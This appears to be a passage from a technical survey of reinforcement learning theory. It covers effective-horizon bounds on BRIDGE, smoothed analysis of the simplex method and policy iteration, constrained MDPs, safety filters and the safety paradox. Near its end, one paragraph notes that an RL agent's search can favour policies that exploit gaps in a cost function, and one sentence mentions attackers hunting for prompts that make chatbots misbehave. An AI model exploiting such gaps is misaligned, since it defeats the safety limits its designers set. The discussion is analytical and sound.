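Random play is a good enough guide in this game for k = 1 to work. The formula for m gives an H of at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps. The formula is pessimistic because it depends on the most difficult state, even if GORP rarely reaches it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also used the table to bound the probability of a mistake at each step and combined these probabilities over the episode. This lowers H to 8.1, or about 2,400 random episodes for each action at each step, and lowers the bound to 18 million steps.

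PPO needed 329,000 steps and DQN needed 40,000, so the final bound was about 55 times too high for PPO and 450 times too high for DQN. The worst-case bound was about 5 × 10¹⁹ times too high for PPO.

The effective-horizon bound for the 100-step version is 2.7 × 10³⁰ steps. This version is harder, as the bound predicts, but PPO scored only one point below the maximum. The bound applies to finding a perfect policy, so it doesn't indicate how good an imperfect one will be.

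Pong shows a different weakness. For a 30-step version of the game, the effective horizon gives a bound of about 5 billion steps. GORP needed 84 million, while PPO needed only 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learned to hit the ball once and then reused the skill in later rallies, while GORP has to learn each step separately.

### Changing the reward or the starting policy

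A useful theory should also predict whether a change to the training method will help. Laidlaw and colleagues first tested this with reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for progress, such as moving towards the goal, picking up a key or opening a door. They made 77 shaped versions of the 33 gridworlds and compared the predicted change in training time with the measured change. They included only cases where the algorithm succeeded both with and without shaping.

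| Bound | PPO: correlation | PPO: median error factor | DQN: correlation | DQN: median error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Other three (predict no change) | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.9 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but these figures only partly support this. The effective horizon was better at predicting which changes would help PPO most, while the planning window was better for DQN. For both algorithms, assuming that shaping made no difference gave a smaller typical error than either bound.

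In the second test, PPO started from a pre-trained policy in 82 environments. The Atari policies imitated recordings of human players, and the Procgen policies were trained on 500 other levels of the same game. Replacing the random play in GORP with the pre-trained policy gives the new effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the new effective horizon predicted the change in training time accurately, while the covering length's prediction was very inaccurate. The remaining three bounds do not depend on the starting policy, so they cannot predict any change.

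### Environments with chance

GORP relies on repeating the same actions and reaching the same state, which is often impossible if chance affects what happens. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to such cases with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). SQIRL also explores by playing at random, but it trains a neural network on the results to estimate the random-play value of each action, including in states the agent has never visited. If looking one action ahead is not enough, SQIRL updates the estimates up to four times, each time assuming that the agent will choose the best action at the following step.

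The tests used modified BRIDGE environments in which each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. To solve an environment, an agent now had to match the best possible average reward over 100 episodes. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those where both failed. The rank correlation between the number of steps SQIRL and PPO needed was 0.83, compared with 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

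These results suggest that PPO, like SQIRL, succeeds in many games because random play already contains most of the information needed to choose well. They are weaker evidence for the proven bound on SQIRL's training time. That bound uses a version of the effective horizon for stochastic environments, but the experiments compare the algorithms' measured steps with one another, not with the bound. SQIRL also had a tuning advantage because the researchers searched for the best k and m separately in each environment.

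### Limits of the evidence

The effective horizon is hard to use for predicting the difficulty of a new task, because calculating it requires the full table of states. Training PPO or DQN for 5 million steps generally took two to eight hours, while the largest tables took days to build and analyse. An engineer with a simulator good enough to produce the table could usually find out how difficult the task is sooner by training the agent in the simulator.

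Laidlaw and colleagues developed the effective horizon after finding the random-play pattern in BRIDGE, then tested it mainly on BRIDGE, so the correlation of 0.81 may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar environments. The 155 environments are also not fully independent, since eight are versions of Breakout and eight are versions of Freeway. The later tests changed the rewards, the starting policy or the amount of randomness, but most of them used the same games. A stronger test would be to calculate the bounds for a new set of environments before anyone trained an agent in them.

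BRIDGE contains no costs or cost limits. Its closest equivalent to a safety problem is a set of gridworlds in which the agent has to get past either walls or lava. A wall only blocks the agent, but stepping into lava ends the episode without a reward. The table compares three pairs of gridworlds, each with a wall version and a lava version.

| Gridworld | Exploration-bonus bound, both versions | Effective-horizon bound: walls | Effective-horizon bound: lava | PPO steps: walls | PPO steps: lava |
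|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S9N1 | 104,000 | 6.3 million | 7.8 million | 76,500 | 126,000 |
| S9N2 | 79,800 | 10.1 million | 16.3 million | 96,300 | 293,000 |
| S11N5 | 51,000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 trillion | 542,000 | Over 5 million |

Lava slowed learning in all three pairs. The effective-horizon bound rose each time, with the largest increase in the gridworld where PPO failed. The exploration-bonus bound was the same with and without lava because it depends only on the numbers of states, actions and steps. Three pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that a bound can reflect how much a hazard slows learning. The study did not measure how often the agent stepped into the lava, so PPO could have stepped into it thousands of times and still counted as successful.

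### What a version with cost limits would measure

Researchers could build a constrained version of BRIDGE by adding a cost to each entry in the tables, for example 1 for stepping into lava or losing a life. For the smaller tables, they could then calculate the lowest possible expected cost, which gives the Slater constant for a given limit, and the best policy within that limit. They could also calculate the exact expected cost of every policy that appeared during training, instead of estimating it from sampled episodes.

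In each environment, researchers would train algorithms such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian and record the number of steps until a policy was both within the limit and close to the best reward, as well as the total amount by which earlier policies exceeded the limit. The step counts would test whether sample-complexity bounds that use the Slater constant rank constrained problems correctly, and the total excess would test bounds on violations during training. The tables would also supply ε in CPO's bound, which the original experiments did not report, so researchers could compare the excess the bound allows with the actual excess at each update.

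Such a study could also show whether random play is as good a guide to cost as it is to reward. It may not be, because an agent moving at random along a narrow path beside lava will probably fall in, making the path look dangerous even if a careful agent could follow it safely. A constrained form of GORP might do better if it finished its episodes with a cautious policy instead of random play, much as the pre-training test used a policy learned from people.

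## Smoothed analysis: explaining why worst cases are rare

In the BRIDGE environments that PPO solved, the worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of about 70 billion. Computer scientists had found the same kind of mismatch decades earlier with the simplex method, an algorithm that businesses use to plan production. It was fast on nearly every problem people gave it, yet theorists proved that some problems with only a hundred variables could take it longer than the age of the universe. Smoothed analysis is a way to prove that such hard problems are rare, in the sense that a small random change to one almost always makes it easy.

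### The simplex method

In a linear program, the task is to choose d numbers that make one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping n other weighted sums within limits:

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b.

A factory might choose how much of each of d products to make, with n limits on labour, materials and machine time. The allowed choices form a d-dimensional shape with flat sides, and if a best choice exists, one is normally at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. If several neighbours are better, a pivot rule determines which one the method moves to.

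*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) notes that in practice the number of moves the simplex method makes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed d-dimensional cube on which the method can visit all 2ᵈ corners, or about 10³⁰ when d is 100. Later researchers built similar examples for almost every major pivot rule.

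Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. Worst-case analysis also ranks the ellipsoid method above the simplex method because the ellipsoid method never needs exponential time, but in practice the ellipsoid method is much slower.

### Smoothed complexity

Theorists first proved that the simplex method is fast on average over random linear programs. Few people found this convincing, because a factory's linear program has a structure that random numbers lack. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) combined worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks the worst input it can find, and the algorithm has to solve a version of that input with small random changes.

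In a later survey with the same title, Spielman and Teng give exact definitions. Let T(x) be the running time on input x, and let r be a random vector, for example with Gaussian entries. For inputs of size n,

- worst-case complexity = max over x of T(x)
- average-case complexity = average over r of T(r)
- smoothed complexity = max over x of [average over r of T(x + σ‖x‖r)].

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, so σ sets the size of the noise relative to the input. As σ approaches zero, smoothed complexity approaches the worst case, and when σ is large, the perturbed input is mostly noise. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its smoothed complexity is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ.

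Suppose an algorithm takes one second on every input except those in an interval of width 10⁻⁹, where it takes a million seconds. If the noise is uniform over a width of 0.01, an input aimed at the slow interval lands in it with probability at most 10⁻⁷, which adds 0.1 seconds to the average. The worst case is a million seconds, but the smoothed complexity is about 1.1 seconds. If the slow interval were wider than the noise, an input at its center would stay inside it, and the smoothed complexity would also be a million seconds.

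Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity when it uses a pivot rule that follows the outline of the shape's shadow on a plane. The number of corners on this outline limits the number of moves. After the noise is added, the outline turns by an appreciable angle at most corners. The turns around a polygon add up to 360 degrees, so an outline that turned by at least one degree at every corner could have no more than 360 corners.

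Their result explained the speed of the simplex method only in a loose sense. The original bound was σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. For 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.0001, this is about 10⁴²⁸ moves, although the shape has at most 10⁵⁹ corners, so the bound is vacuous. Bach and Huiberts reduced it to

σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4)

when σ is small, leaving out constants. The same example now gives somewhat under a billion moves, where a real solver might take a few hundred. They achieved this by letting the algorithm choose the shadow plane partly at random, so that the proof relies less on noise in the input. They also proved that when the number of constraints is very large, no pivot rule can improve on the power of σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

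### A constrained Markov decision process as a linear program

A CMDP with finitely many states and known dynamics is itself a linear program. The trick is to choose how often the agent takes each action instead of choosing the policy directly. Let q(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The problem becomes

maximise Σ r(s, a) q(s, a)

subject to

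- Σₐ q(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ c(s, a) q(s, a) ≤ d
- q(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here r and c are the reward and cost of each action, p₀ gives the starting probabilities and P the transition probabilities. The first line gives a balance equation for each state, which requires the agent to leave the state as often as it enters it or starts there. The policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) divided by the total of q over all actions in s. For a warehouse with 1,000 squares and 10 actions, the program has 10,000 variables, 1,000 balance equations and one constraint for the cost limit.

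That single row accounts for the random choices in the best policy. A corner has at most as many non-zero variables as there are rows, which is one more than the number of states. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action, so some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

The simplex theorem does not show that solving CMDPs has polynomial smoothed complexity, because it requires noise on every entry of A, including the zeros. Christ and Yannakakis (2022) point out in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* that this would create transitions that do not exist in the original problem. For example, a robot could jump through a wall. The transition probabilities would also no longer sum to 1. They therefore add noise only to rewards and nonzero transition probabilities, and adjust the probabilities to keep their sum at 1.

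### The counterexample: policy iteration

With this more realistic noise, Christ and Yannakakis studied policy iteration, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process without a cost limit. Ronald Howard's version from 1960 works as follows:

1. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy.
2. In each state, it looks for an action that would do better if the agent followed the current policy afterwards.
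3. It switches every such state to its best alternative at once, and repeats until there is nothing left to switch.

Policy iteration resembles the simplex method, with policies in place of corners, and it is also fast in practice but exponential in the worst case. Christ and Yannakakis proved that smoothed analysis does not explain this gap for policy iteration. They built a decision process with N states on which Howard's policy iteration needs at least 2^Ω(N^(1/3)) rounds, even after any change of up to 1/N in the rewards and probabilities. The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor were 1, a million states would require 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

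Christ and Yannakakis's construction forces the algorithm to count in binary. Some states serve as bits, with one action for 0 and another for 1, and the algorithm has to pass through every number before it reaches the optimal policy, in which all the bits are 1. An earlier example, by John Fearnley in 2010, relied on exponentially large rewards and exponentially small probabilities, and Christ and Yannakakis could not make it withstand noise. They replaced these extreme values with groups of ordinary states that have nearly the same effect even when their rewards and probabilities change slightly. All problems close to the constructed one are therefore also hard, and random noise of this size cannot make it easy.

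The speed of policy iteration needs another explanation, and discounting is part of it. The lower bound applies to total and average reward. If γ is fixed, at 0.99 for example, earlier theorems show that Howard's method takes a polynomial number of rounds even in the worst case. Planning for episodes of fixed length avoids the problem because a program can work backwards from the last step.

Another part may be the absence of chance. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (Loff and Skomra, 2024) proves that, in two-player games where each move has a fixed result, a variant of policy iteration runs in polynomial time with high probability after small random changes to the payoffs. Other researchers had claimed a similar result in 2011 and later retracted it. The 2024 proof requires the games to have a certain structure. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) remove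 that requirement in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, and also bound the average running time. They think the 2022 counterexample rules out an extension to games with chance, but strictly it applies to Howard's rule, and Loff and Skomra observe that a different switching rule might still work.

### Whether random noise resembles real problems

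The simplex result has also been criticized as an explanation, including by Bach and Huiberts themselves. With two colleagues, they argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) that real linear programs do not look like worst cases plus noise. Usually fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a real constraint matrix are non-zero, while Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero entries does not solve the problem, because one well-known pivot rule is still very slow on the Klee–Minty cube after small changes to those entries.

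The theory also seems to give the wrong practical advice. Its bounds improve as the noise grows, which suggests that rougher data should make the solver faster, but software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible. The entries of a real problem also aren't independent. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, independent random changes of 0.1% to the entries of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The entries look arbitrary but must be related in some way that the noise destroys.

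Bach and colleagues propose "by-the-book" analysis, which starts from how people write and use the software. They read the source code of two solvers, studied the manuals of two others and spoke to developers. All the major solvers add small random numbers to the limits or the objective, and accept solutions that violate a constraint by around 10⁻⁶. Using these features and some assumptions about how users scale their problems, the researchers proved a polynomial bound without perturbing the constraint matrix, which suggests that the simplex method is fast partly because of how programmers implement it.

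It is much safer to assume noise that the algorithm adds than noise that nature is supposed to add, because an engineer can check the code. In reinforcement learning, for example, *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes an algorithm that adds a small uniform random number to the reward of every action, so that the best policy is clearly better than the rest.

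The same trick does not guarantee strict safety. Solvers generally shift the limits outward, which enlarges the set of allowed solutions. Raising a cost limit at random would likewise increase the Slater constant ζ, the gap between the limit and the safest policy's cost, but the returned policy could then exceed the original limit, as under relaxed feasibility. Lowering the limit at random keeps the policy safe but can only shrink ζ.

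### Other ways beyond the worst case

Roughgarden lists three aims for the analysis of algorithms: to predict or explain their performance, to identify the best one, and to help people invent new ones. Worst-case analysis has been very productive for the third aim, even where it predicts performance poorly. Smoothed analysis is one of several methods designed to do better on the first two.

Parameterised analysis is a related method in which the bound depends on a measure of how easy the input is. Roughgarden's main example is a computer's cache, a small fast memory that must discard a page of data whenever a new one needs space. With any deterministic rule for discarding pages, the worst case is that the requested page is never in the cache, so all rules look equally bad. But if programs tend to reuse recent pages, theorists can prove that discarding the least recently used page is optimal,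 and that discarding the page that has been in the cache longest is not. The effective horizon and ζ are both parameters of this type.

Another approach assumes that the input has a clear answer. Clustering, or sorting data points into groups, is hard in the worst case but often easy when the groups are distinct enough that small changes to the data would not alter them. Roughgarden sums up this hope as "clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter." There is less reason for this hope with cost limits, because a strict limit on serious accidents forces ζ to be small, so learning could be hardest where safety matters most.

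A parameterised bound is only half of an explanation. Someone also has to show that real inputs have good values of the parameter, either by measuring them or by proving that noise makes bad values unlikely. Spielman and Teng illustrate the second option with the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that looks for a vector x whose inner product with each of n given vectors is positive. Whenever the current x fails for one of them, the algorithm adds that vector, scaled to length 1. It needs at most 1/ν² steps, where ν measures how much room the best solution has. Avrim Blum and John Dunagan proved that after Gaussian noise, the probability of needing more than about

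d³n² log²(n/δ) / (δ²σ²)

steps, times a constant, is at most δ.

### An illustration with a random cost limit

The perceptron's 1/ν² has the same form as the 1/ζ² in the sample-complexity bound for strict feasibility, so a similar calculation is possible for ζ. As an illustration (not a published theorem), suppose the safest policy has an expected cost of 5 and the cost limit is drawn uniformly between 5 and 6. Then ζ is uniform between 0 and 1.

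| Chance that ζ is smaller | ζ | 1/ζ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

For any other interval of width 1, the chance that the problem is feasible with a margin ζ below 0.05 is at most 5%. In the remaining cases, either no policy meets the limit or 1/ζ² is at most 400.

The average of 1/ζ² is still infinite. Values of ζ between 0.5 and 1 contribute 1 to the average, and values between 0.25 and 0.5 contribute 2. Each further band contributes twice as much as the one before, because it is half as likely but its values of 1/ζ² are four times as large. If the interval began at 5.1 instead of 5, ζ would never fall below 0.1 and the average would be finite.

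Asadi and colleagues explain that this difference matters because a randomised algorithm that has bad luck can restart with new random numbers. In smoothed analysis the noise is part of the problem, so a user who draws a hard problem cannot draw another. A bound on the average implies a bound that holds with high probability, but the reverse is false, as the example shows.

An engineer could make the average finite by giving up on hard problems. If training stops once the factor 1/ζ² reaches 10,000, the factor's average falls to 199, but training fails on 1% of problems. The average would also be finite for an algorithm whose running time depended only on the logarithm of 1/ζ². Some methods for solving linear programs with known data depend only on the logarithm of a similar measure of difficulty, but the number of episodes needed to learn from samples can grow with 1/ζ² itself.

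The result depends heavily on the width of the interval. If a limit of 0.01 is uncertain by 10% either way, the interval is only 0.002 wide. There is then a 5% chance that ζ is below 0.0001, and even when it isn't, 1/ζ² can be as high as 100 million. The premise is also doubtful here, because a regulator who demands the lowest achievable accident rate is deliberately setting ζ close to zero, and the limit is not randomly perturbed afterwards.

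### Smoothed online learning

Researchers have applied the same idea to learning from data that an adversary chooses. Suppose a robot has to learn the maximum load that a type of shelf can hold, which is between 0 and 1 tonne. In each round it sees a load, predicts whether the shelf will hold, and then finds out. This is online learning, where the aim is low regret, meaning only a few more mistakes than the best fixed rule would have made.

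An adversary can make the robot wrong every time by picking a load halfway between the heaviest that has held and the lightest that has not, then declaring the opposite of whatever the robot predicts. Some threshold is consistent with all the answers, so the best rule makes no mistakes. Yet the problem is easy when the loads are independent random draws. Theorists express this ease with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 here.

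*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) limits how precisely the adversary can choose loads. In each round, the adversary picks a probability distribution instead of a single load, and no set of loads may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. With σ = 0.01, it can concentrate on any 1% of the range but no less. After 20 halvings, the interval it needs to hit is about a millionth of a tonne wide, so it has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

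The adversary may still react to everything the learner has done, which makes the rounds depend on each other and complicates the proof. Haghtalab and colleagues get around this by showing that T blurred choices fit, with high probability, inside a larger collection of independent uniform draws, with roughly 1/σ draws for each choice. Bounds for independent data then apply. Over T rounds, regret is at most about

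√(T · v · log(T/(vσ))),

where v is the VC dimension, apart from constants and smaller terms. For a million rounds of the shelf problem with σ = 0.01, this is about 4,300 extra mistakes, or 0.4%. Every class of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable in this way.

Most of the earlier efficient algorithms for this setting required as input the distribution that replaces the uniform one. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs neither this distribution nor σ. Before each prediction, it adds Gaussian noise to its record of past examples and picks the rule that best fits the noisy record. Its regret is at most about v√(T/σ), or 10,000 mistakes in the shelf example, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

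It is less clear that the data in reinforcement learning are blurred enough. The agent's choices determine what it sees, and a physical system with many variables can make σ extremely small. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system whose state changes with Gaussian noise, where bounds based on smoothness grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each of 30 variables halved σ, it would be about 10⁻⁹, and the bound √(T/σ) would exceed the number of rounds, T, until T passed a billion.

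Their alternative is to give the learner a simulator of the process that produces the data, however complicated that process is. They assume that the correct labels are fixed in advance, regardless of the learner's predictions. That is reasonable for shelves but doubtful for people, who may walk closer to a robot once they learn that it always stops.

### Opponents, optimisers and rare accidents

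Smoothed analysis assumes that random noise alters the input after an adversary chooses it. But an attacker who looks for a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave chooses the exact text, and nobody adds noise afterwards. Roughgarden considers worst-case thinking rather paranoid for most purposes but makes an exception for security.

Even if a system did add noise to every input, an attacker could keep trying. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the noise has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts. Smoothed analysis considers a single draw of the noise, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can draw repeatedly.

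Training raises a similar problem without any attacker. A reinforcement learning agent searches a huge number of policies for those with high reward. If the cost function has a gap, such as ignoring forklifts, a policy that exploits the gap may score best. A proof that few policies exploit the gap would provide little assurance, because the search favours those policies. Random changes to the world after training would help only if they stopped the exploit from working.

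The other difficulty is that a rare failure of a safety measure may injure someone before anybody notices it, whereas a user who sees the simplex method running too long on a hard problem can switch to another solver. If 10,000 warehouses each had a 5% chance of a very small safety margin, about 500 of them would have one. Their failures might not be independent either, since warehouses with the same layout and robots would tend to fail together.

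Smoothed analysis is still useful for safety questions about computing time and the amount of training data, where a rare bad case means extra computation or data rather than an accident, and where measurement error does affect the inputs. However, no such analysis appears to exist yet for constrained reinforcement learning.

The closest work concerns two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, studied four algorithms that adjust both players' strategies step by step. The known bounds on the number of steps can be arbitrarily large even when each player has only three options. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the payoffs, three of the algorithms need, with high probability, a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the game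 and 1/σ, and grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

The Lagrangian method can also be seen as a game between a policy that raises reward and a penalty weight that punishes excess cost. The simplest iterative algorithm fails to converge in zero-sum games, much as Lagrangian training can oscillate around its cost limit. But Anagnostides and Sandholm add noise only to the payoffs, not to the sets of allowed strategies. In a CMDP, noise on the costs or transition probabilities changes which policies are safe, so a proof would have to cover changes in the safe set as well as the speed of learning.

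## Safety filters: zero violations when the model is right

A limit on expected cost still allows some very bad episodes. A safety filter is meant to prevent every failure by checking each action before the agent takes it and replacing any that could lead to one. If the filter's model of the world is correct, there are no failures, even early in training when the policy is bad.

### Checking each action

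A car that is 20 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has not hit anything, but it may already be unable to stop. A filter therefore needs a set of states from which the car can always avoid a crash. If the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, a car at speed v needs v²/12 metres to stop. The safe set contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s, that distance is 33.3 m, so the car 20 m away is outside the set.

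Suppose the car is 36 m from the wall, the policy proposes to keep driving at 20 m/s, and the filter checks ten times a second. The action would leave the car 34 m away and still able to stop, so the filter allows it. At the next check, the same action would leave only 32 m, which is too little to stop in, so the filter brakes instead and the car stops 0.7 m from the wall. Every action the filter allows keeps the car in the safe set, and every state in the set has at least one such action, so a car that starts in the set never leaves it.

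### Known models, barrier functions and learned safety functions

Filters differ mainly in how engineers obtain the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes several types. A predictive filter uses a model to simulate the result of the proposed action. A shield checks the action in a simplified version of the problem with a finite number of states. Reachability methods calculate the largest possible safe set by finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

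A control barrier function φ gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may only choose actions that satisfy

rate of change of φ ≥ −νφ,

where ν is a positive constant. As φ gets smaller, it has to fall more slowly, so it never reaches zero. For the car, engineers could use the distance to the wall minus v²/12. With ν = 0.5, a car at 20 m/s has to start slowing down 73 m from the wall. Full braking keeps this φ constant, so the car always has an action that satisfies the condition.

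A valid barrier function has to take the machine's limits into account. The distance to the wall does not, so it would not work here, although it is also positive until the crash. With ν = 0.5, the condition would allow the car to drive at 20 m/s until it was 40 m away and then require it to brake at 10 m/s², which its brakes cannot do.

Exact reachability calculations become impractical with more than about six continuous state variables. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to estimate how safe each state is. The network's estimates can be wrong even when the simulator that produced its training data is perfect.

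### A perfect filter and its price in reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward an agent can eventually reach, although engineers have often assumed that filters do. A perfect filter blocks every action that could take the agent out of the largest safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. The proof also assumes that every episode starts inside that set, that rewards are bounded and that the rules of the environment do not change over time.

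A perfect filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available and earns the same reward. Any policy that runs behind the filter behaves safely, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The best possible reward with the filter is therefore the same as for an agent given all the safe policies in advance. The filter can be treated as part of the environment, so an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges behind the filter.

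Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly without crossing a wall. The walls and pillars stayed in the same place throughout, unlike the random layouts in the navigation tasks on which CPO did badly. Both filters used a neural network trained to escape danger as their fallback policy.

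The first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by actions from the fallback policy. If the simulated car reached a known safe state, the filter allowed the proposed action. Otherwise, it used the fallback action. The filter had no violations in five training runs on each task.

This filter relied on two things that a real robot might lack: a simulation of the car's future at every step, and a guarantee that a stopped car was safe. Stopping is safe where nothing else moves, but not on a railway crossing. If the simulator is accurate, a bad fallback policy cannot make this filter unsafe, because the filter relies only on escapes that it has already simulated successfully. A bad fallback would make it reject more actions than necessary, which could reduce reward.

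The second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulating the future. Violations still occurred, but fewer than when CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, ran without a filter. Both filters ran on the same tasks with the same learning algorithm, so the difference in violations supports the theoretical claim that safety during training depends on the filter being correct.

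The results on reward also agree with the theorem. Agents trained behind either filter did as well as unfiltered SAC or better, and on the circling task agents with the simulating filter learned faster and earned a higher final reward. The comparison with CPO is less informative, because the main results cover only 100,000 or 150,000 steps, which allows at most three updates at the batch sizes used in CPO's original experiments. When Oh and colleagues trained CPO for longer, it caught up on the goal task but still earned less on the circling task than the agent with the simulating filter.

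### A barrier condition without a valid barrier function

A method based on barrier functions can also do very badly. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called RESPO, which estimates the chance of a future violation from each state. One of the methods they compared it with used a barrier condition:

rate of change of h + 0.2h ≤ 0.

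Here h is the cost, which is zero in every safe state and positive in unsafe ones. This method had high violations and low rewards on two Safety Gym tasks, CarGoal and PointButton. In a third task, a simulated half-cheetah had to run without going too far to the left, and the method's violations were about ten times higher than the top of the published graph. Its violations were low on the other three tasks.

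Ganai and colleagues do not explain the failures, but their description of the method suggests that h was not a valid barrier function. Its value is zero whether the robot is one metre from a hazard or a hundred, so it does not change as the robot approaches. For the car in the earlier example, the condition would allow full speed until impact. Knowing the distance to the wall was not enough to prevent a crash in that example, and h does not include even the distance.

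The method also used the condition as a constraint in Lagrangian training, with no filter to check individual actions. Such training may reduce violations, but the policy can still choose an action that breaks the condition. The results are therefore not evidence against the barrier function theorem, because two of its premises were not met.

How much a controller must know to guarantee zero violations is itself a mathematical question. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, studied systems of the form

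rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, u is the action, f describes how the state changes without any action, and g describes the effect of actions. They prove that if f is unknown and the controller sees only the current state, no method can guarantee safety. At the edge of the safe set, f might be pushing the system out, and the controller cannot tell in which direction or how hard it has to push back.

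The controller can solve this problem using only its last action and how fast the state was changing. That rate of change already reflects the combined effect of f and the action, so the controller can correct the action without learning f. It still needs a barrier function, the directions in which actions push the state, and limits on how strongly they push. The proof also requires that actions can directly change every part of the state. A car described by its position and speed does not meet this requirement, because braking changes its speed at once but its position only later.

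### The safety paradox

Neural networks that estimate safety learn from unsafe events, but a policy produces fewer of these events as it gets safer. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that the estimates then get worse, which makes the policy less safe again. They call this the safety paradox.

Their safety function has the same form as CCPO's risk score: the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. Suppose an algorithm estimates this average from K independent runs that start in the same state. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N, the expected relative error is at most

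σ|ln γ|/√K + σ²(ln γ)²/γ^μ.

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises and γ^μ falls. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, σ is at least as large for the safer policy. The bound on the error therefore rises.

They illustrate this with an agent that moves one step towards or away from danger at random. The next table applies the bound to such an agent, starting ten steps from a violation, with γ = 0.97 and K = 256. This case is simple enough that we can also calculate the error itself. The paper's formula for σ² mistakenly squares the starting distance, so the table uses a corrected version.

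| Chance of moving towards danger | Unsafe share of samples | Bound on relative error | Calculated relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2% | 520% | 3% |

The bound rises with the error but greatly exaggerates the increase. The error rises about eightfold, while the bound rises about 350-fold. The bound's second term does not contain K, so that term stays the same even with unlimited data, although the true error would shrink to zero.

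The result about σ is also limited to states from which both policies will eventually cause a violation and, at each step, are at least as likely as not to move closer to one. It does not apply to a policy that reliably steers away from danger, which is what engineers want.

Yang and colleagues propose collecting unsafe events on purpose. Their algorithm trains a second policy, the dual policy, to violate the constraint while staying similar to the main policy. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the dual policy collects half of the new data. The algorithm then reweights these data to correct for the difference between the two policies. The total amount of data stays the same.

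The algorithm was tested on 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 2 million steps on each. In most tasks, the dual policy raised the share of unsafe samples about tenfold. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per episode near the end of training for the six tasks with published figures.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | New algorithm without dual policy | With dual policy |
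|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5.55 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| PointPush | 5.17 | 2.27 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 508 | 84 | 2.23 | 0.33 |

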